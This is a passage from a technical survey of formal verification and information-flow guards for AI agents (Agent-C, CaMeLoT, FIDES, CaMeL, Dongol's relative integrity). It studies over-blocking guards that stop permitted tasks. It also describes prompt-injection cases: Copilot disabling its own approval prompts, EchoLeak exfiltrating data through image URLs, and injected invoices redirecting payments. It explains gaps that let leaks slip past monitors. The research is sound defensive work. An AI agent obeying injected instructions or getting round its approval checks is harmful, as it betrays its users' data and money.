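1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, in a form fixed by a grammar. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and has the model rewrite any that is wrong.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C retrieves the facts that the rule mentions, such as who owns Sofia Li's order.
3. Agent-C adds the call to the log and gives both the log and the rule to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 has to determine whether any continuation of the log satisfies the rule.
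4. No continuation does, because the log contains no earlier identification. Agent-C deletes the call and has the model generate another, with a penalty on repeating the first.
5. The model now calls find_user_id_by_email. This call passes, so the tool runs. If it returns the ID of the order's owner, the agent can look up the order.

The test in step 3 applies the definition of a bad prefix. It rejects a call exactly when no acceptable continuation remains, so Agent-C enforces the safety closure of whatever rule the developer writes. Agent-C also rejects a call if Z3 returns no answer within two minutes, which may prevent the agent from completing a task but cannot let a violation through.

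Agent-C can only delete part of a call if it has access to the model's probabilities for each next token. Commercial providers do not reveal all of these, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call. For the small open model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, deleting part of a call used 40 percent fewer input tokens and 54 percent fewer output tokens than requesting a new one.

### What full conformance means

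The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent followed the rules, and the percentage in which it followed them and completed the task.

| Model | Guard | Retail: followed rules | Retail: also completed | Airline: followed rules | Airline: also completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
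| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |

AgentSpec is an earlier framework. Xiao and colleagues describe its rules as combining a triggering event, a test of the current situation and a response. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so the framework's inventors might have achieved better results. Even so, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C when both used the same model.

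Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still carried out the harmful action in 29 percent of the tasks when run without a guard, compared with none when run with Agent-C.

Agent-C's design largely explains the 100 percent result. Agent-C does not execute a call that fails its check, and Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it lets through keeps the log acceptable. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether their code works as designed. The result also depends on three assumptions.

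One assumption is that the formulas express the policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. But the formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", so on its own it would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card.

Checking a rule on a single run also depends on the log recording what really happened. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the consent. Because the agent calls this tool itself, the log proves only that the agent reported a confirmation. For R1, the approval should come from the owner through a channel the assistant cannot write to.

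The third assumption is that no other process changes the tools' data. If a colleague cancels an order between Agent-C's check and the agent's call, the check is out of date.

### Several agents with one budget

The third assumption fails when several agents share the same data. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One is about to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase alone is within the budget, but if both agents check the budget before either spends, they overspend by $5,000.

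Sterling's remedy, Agentic Redux, stops agents from changing shared data directly. Each agent can read only the data it needs and proposes changes to a central program, which can read all of it. The program checks one proposal at a time, commits it only if every declared invariant would still hold, and records each decision in a log that nobody can edit. Sterling proves that no sequence of proposals can break a declared invariant, even if the agents are malicious. The program would enforce a badly written invariant just as strictly.

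This architecture applies Lamport's invariant method, and it covers only safety. In one of Sterling's applications, an organization that has found a security flaw publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its report and reveals the report later. The central program can prevent anyone from resolving the same fingerprint twice. Sterling leaves to a companion paper the requirement that every fingerprint eventually be resolved.

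### Duties that are still open

Agent-C has an "after" operator for such duties, for example that the agent must close every file it opens. While a file is open, Z3 can always find an acceptable continuation in which the agent closes it later, so the open file never causes Agent-C to reject a call. When the agent tries to end the run, Agent-C checks whether the log may end there, and if a duty is unfulfilled, the run ends in an error state. Agent-C can therefore detect a neglected duty but cannot ensure that the agent fulfils it, and the theorem that finished runs follow the rules covers only runs that end without this error.

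In ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, the rules are contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid limits, and the guarantee that refunds stay within them. If the service fails, ContrAgent attributes the fault to the surroundings rather than the agent.

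A guarantee may require that a confirmation eventually follow every refund. The contract stays open after a refund because no finite log can show that the guarantee was violated. If the confirmation is still missing when the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent and records a failure if none comes. Xiao and colleagues prove that checking a run as it happens and checking its log afterwards give the same verdict on safety guarantees, but only the check at the end can find a failure of a guarantee like the refund one.

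A developer can also require the confirmation to be the agent's next action after the refund. ContrAgent then rejects any other action. This rule is a safety property, but the agent can still stop without confirming anything, like the seller in Schneider's example who takes the money and does nothing more. An edit automaton would hold the refund back until the confirmation is ready, but that does not work if the confirmation has to quote the refund's reference number.

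### Checking the plan before the run

A guard that reads the log has no information about what the agent will do next, but some agents write a complete plan before they act. In CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind that tracks where each piece of data came from, a language model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks this program before any tool runs.

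Their main application is an agent that handles alerts in a security operations centre. One rule says that if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or escalate it to the incident response team. A short plan, simpler than the ones in the paper, shows how the check works:

```
ticket = create_incident_ticket(...)
result = scan_attachments(alert)
if result == "clean":
    resolve_incident(ticket)
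```

1. CaMeLoT parses the program and identifies its tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It builds a finite-state model with a state for each point in the program. Labels record which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether any argument comes from an untrusted source. The model omits the condition of the "if", so both branches are possible:

```
start --> create ticket --> scan --> resolve --> done
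                             |                    ^
                             +--------------------+
```

3. The rule becomes a formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can distinguish "on every path" (A) from "on some path" (E). With G for "always" and F for "eventually", it is AG(create → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)). In words, whenever the plan creates a ticket, every path from there reaches a resolution or an escalation.
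4. A model checker called nuXmv examines all paths. Here it returns a counterexample: create the ticket, scan the attachments, finish.
5. CaMeLoT describes this path in ordinary language and asks the planner to repair the plan. The planner might add an "else" branch that escalates the ticket. The new plan passes, and CaMeL can begin to execute it.

A trial run with clean attachments would not have revealed the open ticket. The check finds it without calling any tool.

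Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules. They wrote one safe plan of eight tool calls and, for each rule, an unsafe variant. Under the 1985 definitions the rules fall into these classes:

| Rule | Class | What the unsafe plan does |
|---|---|---|
| S1: no isolation of a host until the agent has confirmed the host | neither | isolates first |
| S2: no isolating, blocking or disabling before a request for approval | safety | isolates without a request |
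| S3: the plan isolates the host | liveness | never isolates it |
| S4: the agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens | liveness | leaves the ticket open |
| S5: isolation does not directly follow the scan of attachments | safety | isolates right after the scan |
| S6: no isolation, escalation or approval request before a ticket exists | safety | acts before it opens a ticket |
| S7: no blocking of an IP address from an untrusted source | safety | blocks such an address |

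CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and caught all seven unsafe ones. A simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each call separately, caught only the violation of S7. This was expected, since Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. In a second test, a language model wrote the plans from requests designed to produce bad ones, such as one to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plans in all four cases. These small tests show that the method works on short plans, but not how often it would catch errors in a real security centre.

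### Why the proof works and what it assumes

Unlike the log, which records only past steps, the plan contains every step the agent still has to take. In the eight-step safe plan, the agent opens the ticket at the fifth step and resolves it at the eighth. The number of remaining steps falls with each step, so it serves as the decreasing measure that a liveness proof needs. A plan with branches and loops has more paths, but the model still has finitely many states. Any path that leaves a ticket open forever either finishes the plan or goes round a loop, and the model checker can find both kinds.

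The proof assumes that every tool call returns. In the model, each call has a step that leads to the next, and Nikolaou and colleagues treat the tools as black boxes. The sixth step of the safe plan requests approval from the incident response team. If the tool waits for an answer and nobody is on duty, the plan stops there with the ticket open, despite the proof that the agent will resolve it. The assumption that calls return is the fairness assumption of earlier liveness proofs, and whoever runs the tools has to guarantee it. A planner could add a time limit, after which the agent escalates the ticket. The model would then contain both outcomes, and S4 could hold in each. But escalating a ticket is also a tool call, so someone must still ensure that it works.

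It also assumes that a call succeeds. S2 is described as "human approval before strong action", but its formula requires only that the agent has requested approval. The safe plan sends the request and isolates the host in the next step, even if approval is refused. Agent-C's rule for order lookups avoids this problem by requiring the earlier identification to have succeeded. A guard can test this condition because, unlike a check of the plan, it has access to the output of each earlier call.

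Safety checks during the run can undermine the proof too. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL may reject a call in a plan that CaMeLoT has accepted, because some facts, such as who may read a file, become known only during the run. If CaMeL stops the plan after the agent has opened a ticket, the agent has followed CaMeL's rule but violated S4. To satisfy both, a developer would need a fallback that escalates open tickets whenever CaMeL stops a plan.

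The model leaves out branch conditions, which makes the check stricter than necessary. Suppose the planner writes two separate "if" statements, one that resolves the ticket if the attachments are clean and one that escalates it if they are not. Every real run does one or the other, but the model also contains a path that skips both, so CaMeLoT rejects a correct plan. Loops in the model can also repeat or end at any time, so it includes a run that never leaves the loop. A duty after the loop then appears unmet unless the checker assumes that loops end.

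For rules that say "on some path", the extra paths have the opposite effect. CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request, to catch plans that break no rule but do not do what the user asked. In one example, the user wants a bank agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious. The extracted formula requires that some path lead to a password change after the agent checks the transactions. Because the model omits the plan's condition for the change, the formula holds even if that condition can never be true. The formula can still catch a plan that contains no password change.

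CaMeLoT needs a fixed plan, because the model checker can examine only the next call when an agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one.

### The cost of blocking

With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed every retail rule but completed 53 percent of the tasks. In the τ-bench experiment mentioned earlier from the review by Dantas and colleagues, 94 percent of unsafe actions were stopped, but in most settings under 5 percent of tasks were completed safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. They list the study as "Verifier Tax" and rate its risk of bias as moderate.

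The best explanation is that the guard enforced part of a safety property and no liveness property. It blocked unsafe actions but did not supply the safe actions needed to complete the task. The agents then tried other unsafe routes, and some attempts succeeded because the guard missed 6 percent of them. If an agent makes twenty unsafe attempts and the guard has an independent 94 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all twenty is 29 percent. A run can therefore fail because the agent never finishes or because an unsafe action gets through, and the headline figure does not separate these two kinds of failure.

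These numbers are weak evidence for a general law. Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the certainty of their review's nine principal claims, and gave seven the lowest rating, Very Low. They expect further studies to produce substantially different figures for those seven.

Other experiments suggest that the size of this drawback depends heavily on the guard. Xiao and colleagues ran the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains of SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents for banks, hotels, libraries and similar organizations must follow a written procedure.

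| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| the procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| a second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent and the second language model blocked the same number of forbidden tasks, but the second model also prevented most of the permitted ones. Precise rules avoid much of this problem. Explaining each refusal does too, and ContrAgent tells the agent which rule it broke and, where possible, what to do first. The explanation helps only if the agent acts on it, and in healthcare, completion fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent received the explanation and did not try again.

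ContrAgent's result probably shows it at its best, because Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures that determine which tasks the benchmark permits. Everyday office work doesn't have a written procedure for every request. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software is the basis of ContrAgent.

Counting every broken rule equally can also mislead. On a newer version of τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 percent of tasks in all four consecutive attempts, depending on the domain. If any broken rule counts as a failure, that rate falls to zero. But 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking this rule harms nobody, and a guard that enforced it strictly would interrupt nearly every conversation.

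### From sentences to formulas

A guard or a model checker applies the formula it receives, so a wrong formula leads to false assurance. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck of the whole field. They report that 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations were correct, but this range comes from a single planning-language benchmark and does not directly measure how well models translate rules like R1. More generally, they find that language models usually produce formulas with correct syntax but often with the wrong meaning. Detecting a wrong meaning requires someone who knows the rule's purpose, whereas a program can detect bad syntax.

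To reduce errors, Nikolaou and colleagues have the language model choose from ten patterns, such as "b only after a", and fill in the names of tools instead of writing formulas itself. Ordinary code then checks the names and produces the formula. When four models wrote CTL directly, the weakest produced a fully valid set of formulas for 12 of 97 tasks and the best for 96. With the patterns, all 97 sets were valid. In a separate test of content, the model identified exactly the required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. That test checked which tools the agent had to use to change something, but not whether the formula put them in the right order.

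Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy document. An agent using these rules had the same conformance and completion rates as one using the handwritten rules, although the two sets of rules were not identical. The result is encouraging, but it covers one small agent model and one group of tasks, and the policy document was unusually explicit.

Experts also write rules that are stricter than their descriptions, possibly by mistake. S1 has the same fault as the "until" version of R1, since a plan that closes a false alarm without confirming or isolating anything violates it. An example contract from Xiao and colleagues also has this fault, because a session without an approval ends in failure even if no customer asks for a refund. Xiao and colleagues translate every formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. A developer can also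 test each formula on a few short logs that should clearly pass or fail, starting with one in which nothing happens.

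## Information-flow and purpose limits on AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Agent-C and CaMeLoT check which actions an agent takes and in what order. Owners also want to limit what influences those actions. Text from outsiders should not steer the agent (an integrity requirement), and private data should not affect what the agent discloses (a confidentiality requirement). R3 is a confidentiality requirement because the slots the agent offers must not depend on why a slot is busy.

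Attackers have broken both kinds of requirement with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes two published cases. In one, a comment in a source file made GitHub Copilot's agent mode turn off its own approval prompts and run a command. In the other, called EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put its user's data into the web address of an image, which the user's software then fetched.

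The integrity requirement has the same form as the formula for R3, with the untrusted text as the protected input:

∀π. ∀π′. (action_π = action_π′) W (trusted_π ≠ trusted_π′)

Here "trusted" means the owner's instructions, data from trusted sources and the language model's random numbers. Both requirements are forms of noninterference, so they are 2-safety properties by the definitions. If the assistant pays a stranger after reading an invoice, you can't tell from the log alone that the invoice caused the payment. A second run with the same instructions and a different invoice could show that it did.

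### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to meet these requirements while monitoring only one run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system. Both systems attach labels to data and check the labels before each tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that a label in CaMeL records where a value came from and who may read it. A policy is a short Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

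In FIDES, a label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A language model's reply gets the combined label of the whole conversation, since FIDES cannot tell which parts the model used. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

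- An agent may make a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- An agent may send data only to people who may read it.

The table shows how the labels develop if the office assistant has to answer a client's mail.

| Step | Is the conversation trusted? | Who may read it? | May the assistant now write to the client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gives the task. | yes | everybody | yes |
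| The assistant reads the busy hours. | yes | owner and client | yes |
| It reads the reasons for them. | yes | owner | no |
| It reads the client's mail. | no | owner | no, for both reasons |

Both policies are safety properties of a labeled log, so a guard can enforce them by refusing the call. For data that passes through the conversation, they are stricter than the requirements they replace. An assistant that reads the reasons but ignores them satisfies R3, but FIDES would stop it from writing to the client. The last row is worse for an office assistant, because reading a client's mail is enough to prevent an answer.

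FIDES can keep restricted data out of the main conversation so that it blocks fewer actions. It stores the client's mail under a variable name, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the mail. If the task requires reading the mail, a separate model without tools reads it and returns its answer in a fixed format. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement, the dual-LLM pattern, to Simon Willison and counts both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations.

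A FIDES policy may let a yes-or-no answer through even if it comes from restricted data, because the answer carries at most one bit. That would be a mistake for R3, since one bit is enough to reveal whether an appointment is medical.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Using GPT-4o with the policies on, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner that keeps everything in one conversation.

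### Dependence through control flow

Labels on data can miss information that passes through an agent's decisions. Suppose the assistant has two tools that take no arguments, one that offers the client the next free morning and one that offers the next free afternoon. If the assistant reads the reason and then picks the morning tool only for medical appointments, the client can learn the reason from the offer. The policy on sending data still allows both calls, because neither has an argument that carries private data.

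Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove explicit secrecy, which means that private data do not change what outsiders see as long as the sequence of tool calls stays the same. Private data may still affect which sequence the agent chooses. They say full noninterference would in practice forbid nearly every outward call after an agent has read something private.

The experimental version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026 comes close to such a ban. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), explains that this version checks each call against the label of everything the model has read during the run. FIDES would therefore block both of the assistant's tools if their developer had declared that they send to the public. The announcement lists this strictness as a current limitation, since one untrusted text makes the rest of the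 run untrusted unless the developer removes it. It also warns that a data source without a label counts as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can defeat the check.

CaMeL does track many decisions. If a plan sends a mail inside a branch that depends on a private value, CaMeL blocks the mail. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a gap that researchers had known in other systems for decades. This version for the assistant has two variables that are public at the start:

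```
plain = True
early = True
if reason == "medical":
    plain = False
if plain:
    early = False
if early:
    offer("Monday")
else:
    offer("Wednesday")
```

CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes.

| Point in the program | Medical appointment | Staff meeting |
|---|---|---|
| after the first "if" | plain is False and private | plain is True and public |
| after the second "if" | early is True and public | early is False and public |
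| offer | Monday | Wednesday |

In the medical run, the program skips the assignment to `early`, so that variable keeps its public label even though its value depends on the reason. Both offers then pass the check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes more broadly that the plans inherit Python features, such as exceptions that change what runs next, which prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

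### A proof for agents that write code

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to close such gaps. Every value and conversation has a label. If a language model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so its results cannot have a less restrictive label. If a program tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on private data, the interpreter stops the run.

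The same rule, applied to the variables above, would stop the medical run at `plain = False`. The stop itself leaks information, because the client gets an offer only if the reason is not medical. Garby and colleagues accept such leaks, as is usual in research on information flow, but point out that the leak must not be repeatable. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks information in that loop, so an attacker who can influence the retries could extract a secret one bit at a time.

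Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that make random choices and may not finish. For an observer with a given level of access, take two starting situations that differ only in data the observer may not see. The theorem states that the two resulting sets of probabilities are compatible, meaning that one distribution could give every visible result at least the probability it has in both. For example:

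| Reason | Monday | Wednesday | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical appointment | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| staff meeting | 45% | 50% | 5% |

These rows are compatible because a distribution with 50 percent for each day covers both. If a staff meeting led to Wednesday 55 percent of the time and never failed to give a result, the larger values for the two days would add up to 105 percent, and the rows would be incompatible. Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between two compatible rows, half the sum of the differences, is at most the average probability of no result. Here the distance and the average are both 7.5 percent. If the assistant always finishes, compatible rows must be identical.

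The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem describes the same interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and that the probability of a model's reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. A provider whose server remembered earlier conversations would violate the second assumption. The calculus also has no clock, so the theorem does not cover what a client could learn from how long an answer takes.

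Useful agents need exceptions, so the calculus has an explicit command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that such an exception preserves the confidentiality guarantee. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the calculus did about as well as CaMeL without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's performance. Two of 1,296 attacks on the calculus agent succeeded. The theorem does not rule this out, because it cannot show that a developer chose the right labels and exceptions.

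*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes another approach to the loop around the interpreter. The model writes programs in Haskell, and before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it does not fit the policy. The developer's own code, including the part that retries failed attempts, must pass the same checker.

### Why one log cannot show a purpose violation

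All these mechanisms stop some harmless behaviour. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor that sees only one run cannot detect violations of requirements like R3 without such false alarms. Its example is also a scheduling assistant, whose purpose allows it to base offers on the busy hours but not on the reasons for them.

For a run t, let low(t) be the declared purpose and the other inputs that are not sensitive, hi(t) the sensitive information the assistant can read, and obs(t) what it discloses. The policy supplies two functions. D selects the part of the sensitive information that the purpose authorizes, here the busy hours, and is therefore a declassification. The function α selects the part of a disclosure that matters, such as the offered slots, any stated reason and the recipient. An assistant satisfies the purpose condition if all its runs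 t and t′ satisfy

low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) → α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Pandey and colleagues prove that the condition is 2-safety. It is also a trace property only in the trivial case where D and low determine every disclosure that matters, so that no pair of runs could violate it. Useful assistants usually still have choices to make, such as which of several free slots to offer.

Their central theorem concerns monitors that judge one run at a time. A monitor of this kind that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose condition at all. The proof is short:

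1. Take any run t, and imagine an assistant that can produce only this run.
2. This assistant satisfies the condition, because t can be compared only with itself.
3. An alarm on t would therefore be false, so the monitor must accept t.
4. The same argument applies to every run, so the monitor accepts them all.

The theorem applies to any verdict that depends only on the run, so a better language model as judge or a more detailed log of the same run would not help. A mechanism that also analysed the assistant's program could do better, as self-composition did with the five-line program, but nobody can yet analyse a large language model that way.

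Pandey and colleagues split an agent's authorization policy into five parts. Only the purpose condition always requires comparing runs. Staying within the user's task, respecting consent and checking delegated authority are safety properties of a single run. The fifth part limits what outputs may be derived from. It includes flows of labelled data that taint tracking can cover, with some false alarms.

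Random choices make detection harder still. An assistant that offers Monday may have tossed a coin between Monday and Wednesday, which reveals nothing about the reason, or it may have chosen the day based on the reason. Pandey and colleagues therefore define their version for random agents in terms of the probabilities of the disclosures, as the HyperPCTL formula for R3 does. They prove that no monitor can decide from one run whether an agent satisfies it.

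Comparing many runs helps but gives only statistical evidence, because however many runs are compared, some leaking assistants will behave too much like harmless ones to be told apart with certainty.

### Tests of guards and agents

Pandey and colleagues examined descriptions of six designs for guarding agents, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that none of the designs compares two runs with the same purpose. They did not run the software.

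Nine language models were then tested as judges of a simple violation involving two runs of an assistant. The assistant offers slot 10 in the run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in the run where the same slot is a confidential interview. Each judge saw ten variants three times, either one action at a time or with both runs together.

| What the judge saw | Result in 30 trials per judge |
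|---|---|
| the violating runs, one action at a time | eight judges blocked none; Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 |
| harmless runs, one action at a time | seven judges blocked none; DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked 2 and Kimi-K2.6 blocked 1 |
| an obviously forbidden message to an outsider | all nine judges blocked 30 |
| both violating runs together | eight judges flagged 30; Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless run. The last row shows that the second run supplied the missing evidence and that some models used it less reliably than others. But a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30, so an operator would need to know how often these judges flag harmless pairs before relying on them.

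To test whether a leading model commits such violations, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent. They kept the busy hours fixed and varied only the hidden reason for them. They found no violations in 80 episodes, which puts an upper limit of 3.7 percent on the violation rate at 95 percent confidence. The audit could have missed a small difference in how often the model offered a particular slot.

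The first analysis reported a leak. Reading the outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that the program had counted an incidental difference in wording. The choice of α, the part of a disclosure that matters, can therefore decide whether an audit finds a violation.

Another experiment tested cumulative consent, which limits how much an agent may disclose in total. Each disclosure can be acceptable on its own even when the total exceeds what the owner agreed to. Like a cap on total resource use, this is a safety property. Without a guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked no harmless runs in the controls. This result supports guards that remember earlier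 actions, but it does not apply to R3, where even a perfect memory of the run would not help.

All of these were small synthetic tasks. They illustrate the theorem, which does not depend on them, but they provide little evidence of how often agents violate purpose limits in real offices.

### False alarms, comparisons and withheld data

An owner who wants R3 could accept false alarms. Once the assistant had read a reason, the guard would block every later email to a client or ask the owner to approve it. Approval is a weak safeguard here because the owner, like the guard, sees only one run, and an offer of Monday looks the same whether or not it depends on the reason. Costa and colleagues add that people tire of confirming requests.

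Comparing runs offline, as Pandey and colleagues did with Claude, avoids interrupting the assistant. The comparison can reveal violations before release, but it covers only the tested cases, and the tester has to repeat it when the provider changes the model.

A mechanism could also make the comparison during operation by running each request a second time with the reasons masked. If the offers differed, only the one from the masked run would be safe to send, so the mechanism might as well always send that one and skip the comparison.

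That amounts to withholding the protected data, which Pandey and colleagues describe as the agent version of secure multi-execution. Their theorem does not rule this out, because withholding data changes what the agent knows instead of checking what it did. This is the best option for R3. An owner who wants a free hour after each medical appointment can still get one by marking that hour as busy in the calendar.

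Withholding works only if a program can separate the authorized information from the rest, as it can in the calendar. If the assistant had to answer an insurer's questions from a medical file, somebody would have to decide which sentences the assistant may use for that purpose, and that decision might need a language model. Offline comparison would then matter more, because it tests whether unauthorized details still affect the answers.

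### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Withholding untrusted text often fails to protect integrity because the text is part of the task. An agent that pays invoices must let an outsider's text determine the amount. Strict noninterference would forbid this, and a declassification policy would have to list the permitted influences for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same guard, but whose model treats untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it. This idea was originally defined for confidentiality, where an agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference lacks.

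In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol applies the comparison to actions. If two runs of the agent have the same trusted inputs but different sequences of trusted inputs and actions, relative integrity requires that the reference be able to produce both sequences from those inputs, possibly with different untrusted text. In Dongol's example, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice says.

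| Instruction hidden in the invoice | Could the reference do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | holds |
| change the payee to Mallory | yes, if an invoice named Mallory as payee | holds |
| also pay Mallory £1,000 | no, it pays only once | fails |
| delete Bob's email afterwards | no, it never deletes anything for this task | fails |

The second row may surprise an owner who expects the money to reach Bob. The reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her, so the weakness is in the plan, which relies on the invoice for the payee's name.

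Dongol proves that the requirement reduces to a condition on each run that has a sibling, which is another run with the same trusted inputs but a different sequence. If a run has a sibling, something other than the trusted inputs affected the agent's behaviour. An agent that always pays Mallory, regardless of the invoice's contents, has no sibling run, so under the definition its behaviour is an ordinary bug. Reaching a verdict therefore requires two runs of the agent and knowledge of what the reference can do.

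Relative integrity is a hyperproperty but not a hypersafety property, because extending a run can repair a violation. For instance, if the reference always sends a receipt after a payment, it cannot match a run that stops at the payment until that run is extended with the receipt.

Leaks and unwanted actions do not always occur together. EchoLeak violates relative security but satisfies relative integrity, because Copilot's answers contain images anyway and an honest email could have led to the same image request. The Copilot comment has the opposite result, because the reference would never have run the command, even though the command revealed nothing.

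An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Dongol describes a support desk whose language model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. An injected email that persuades the model to accept anybody obtains every customer's order details. The desk still passes both tests because the reference could send each of these replies to an honest customer, and its refusals already reveal whether a guessed credential is right. But no single email could obtain two customers' details from the reference. The desk therefore fails Dongol's stronger requirement, relative robustness, which calls for reference runs that reproduce a leak and the accompanying actions together. Checking the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem.

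A single-run guard can guarantee all three relative requirements if it is strict enough. Dongol's "fence" withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The proof holds for any plan and any choice of text the model obeys, provided each injection causes only one tool call and the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. However, the fence also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill after reading it. A list of permitted payees allows that payment and blocks payments to an unknown attacker, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.
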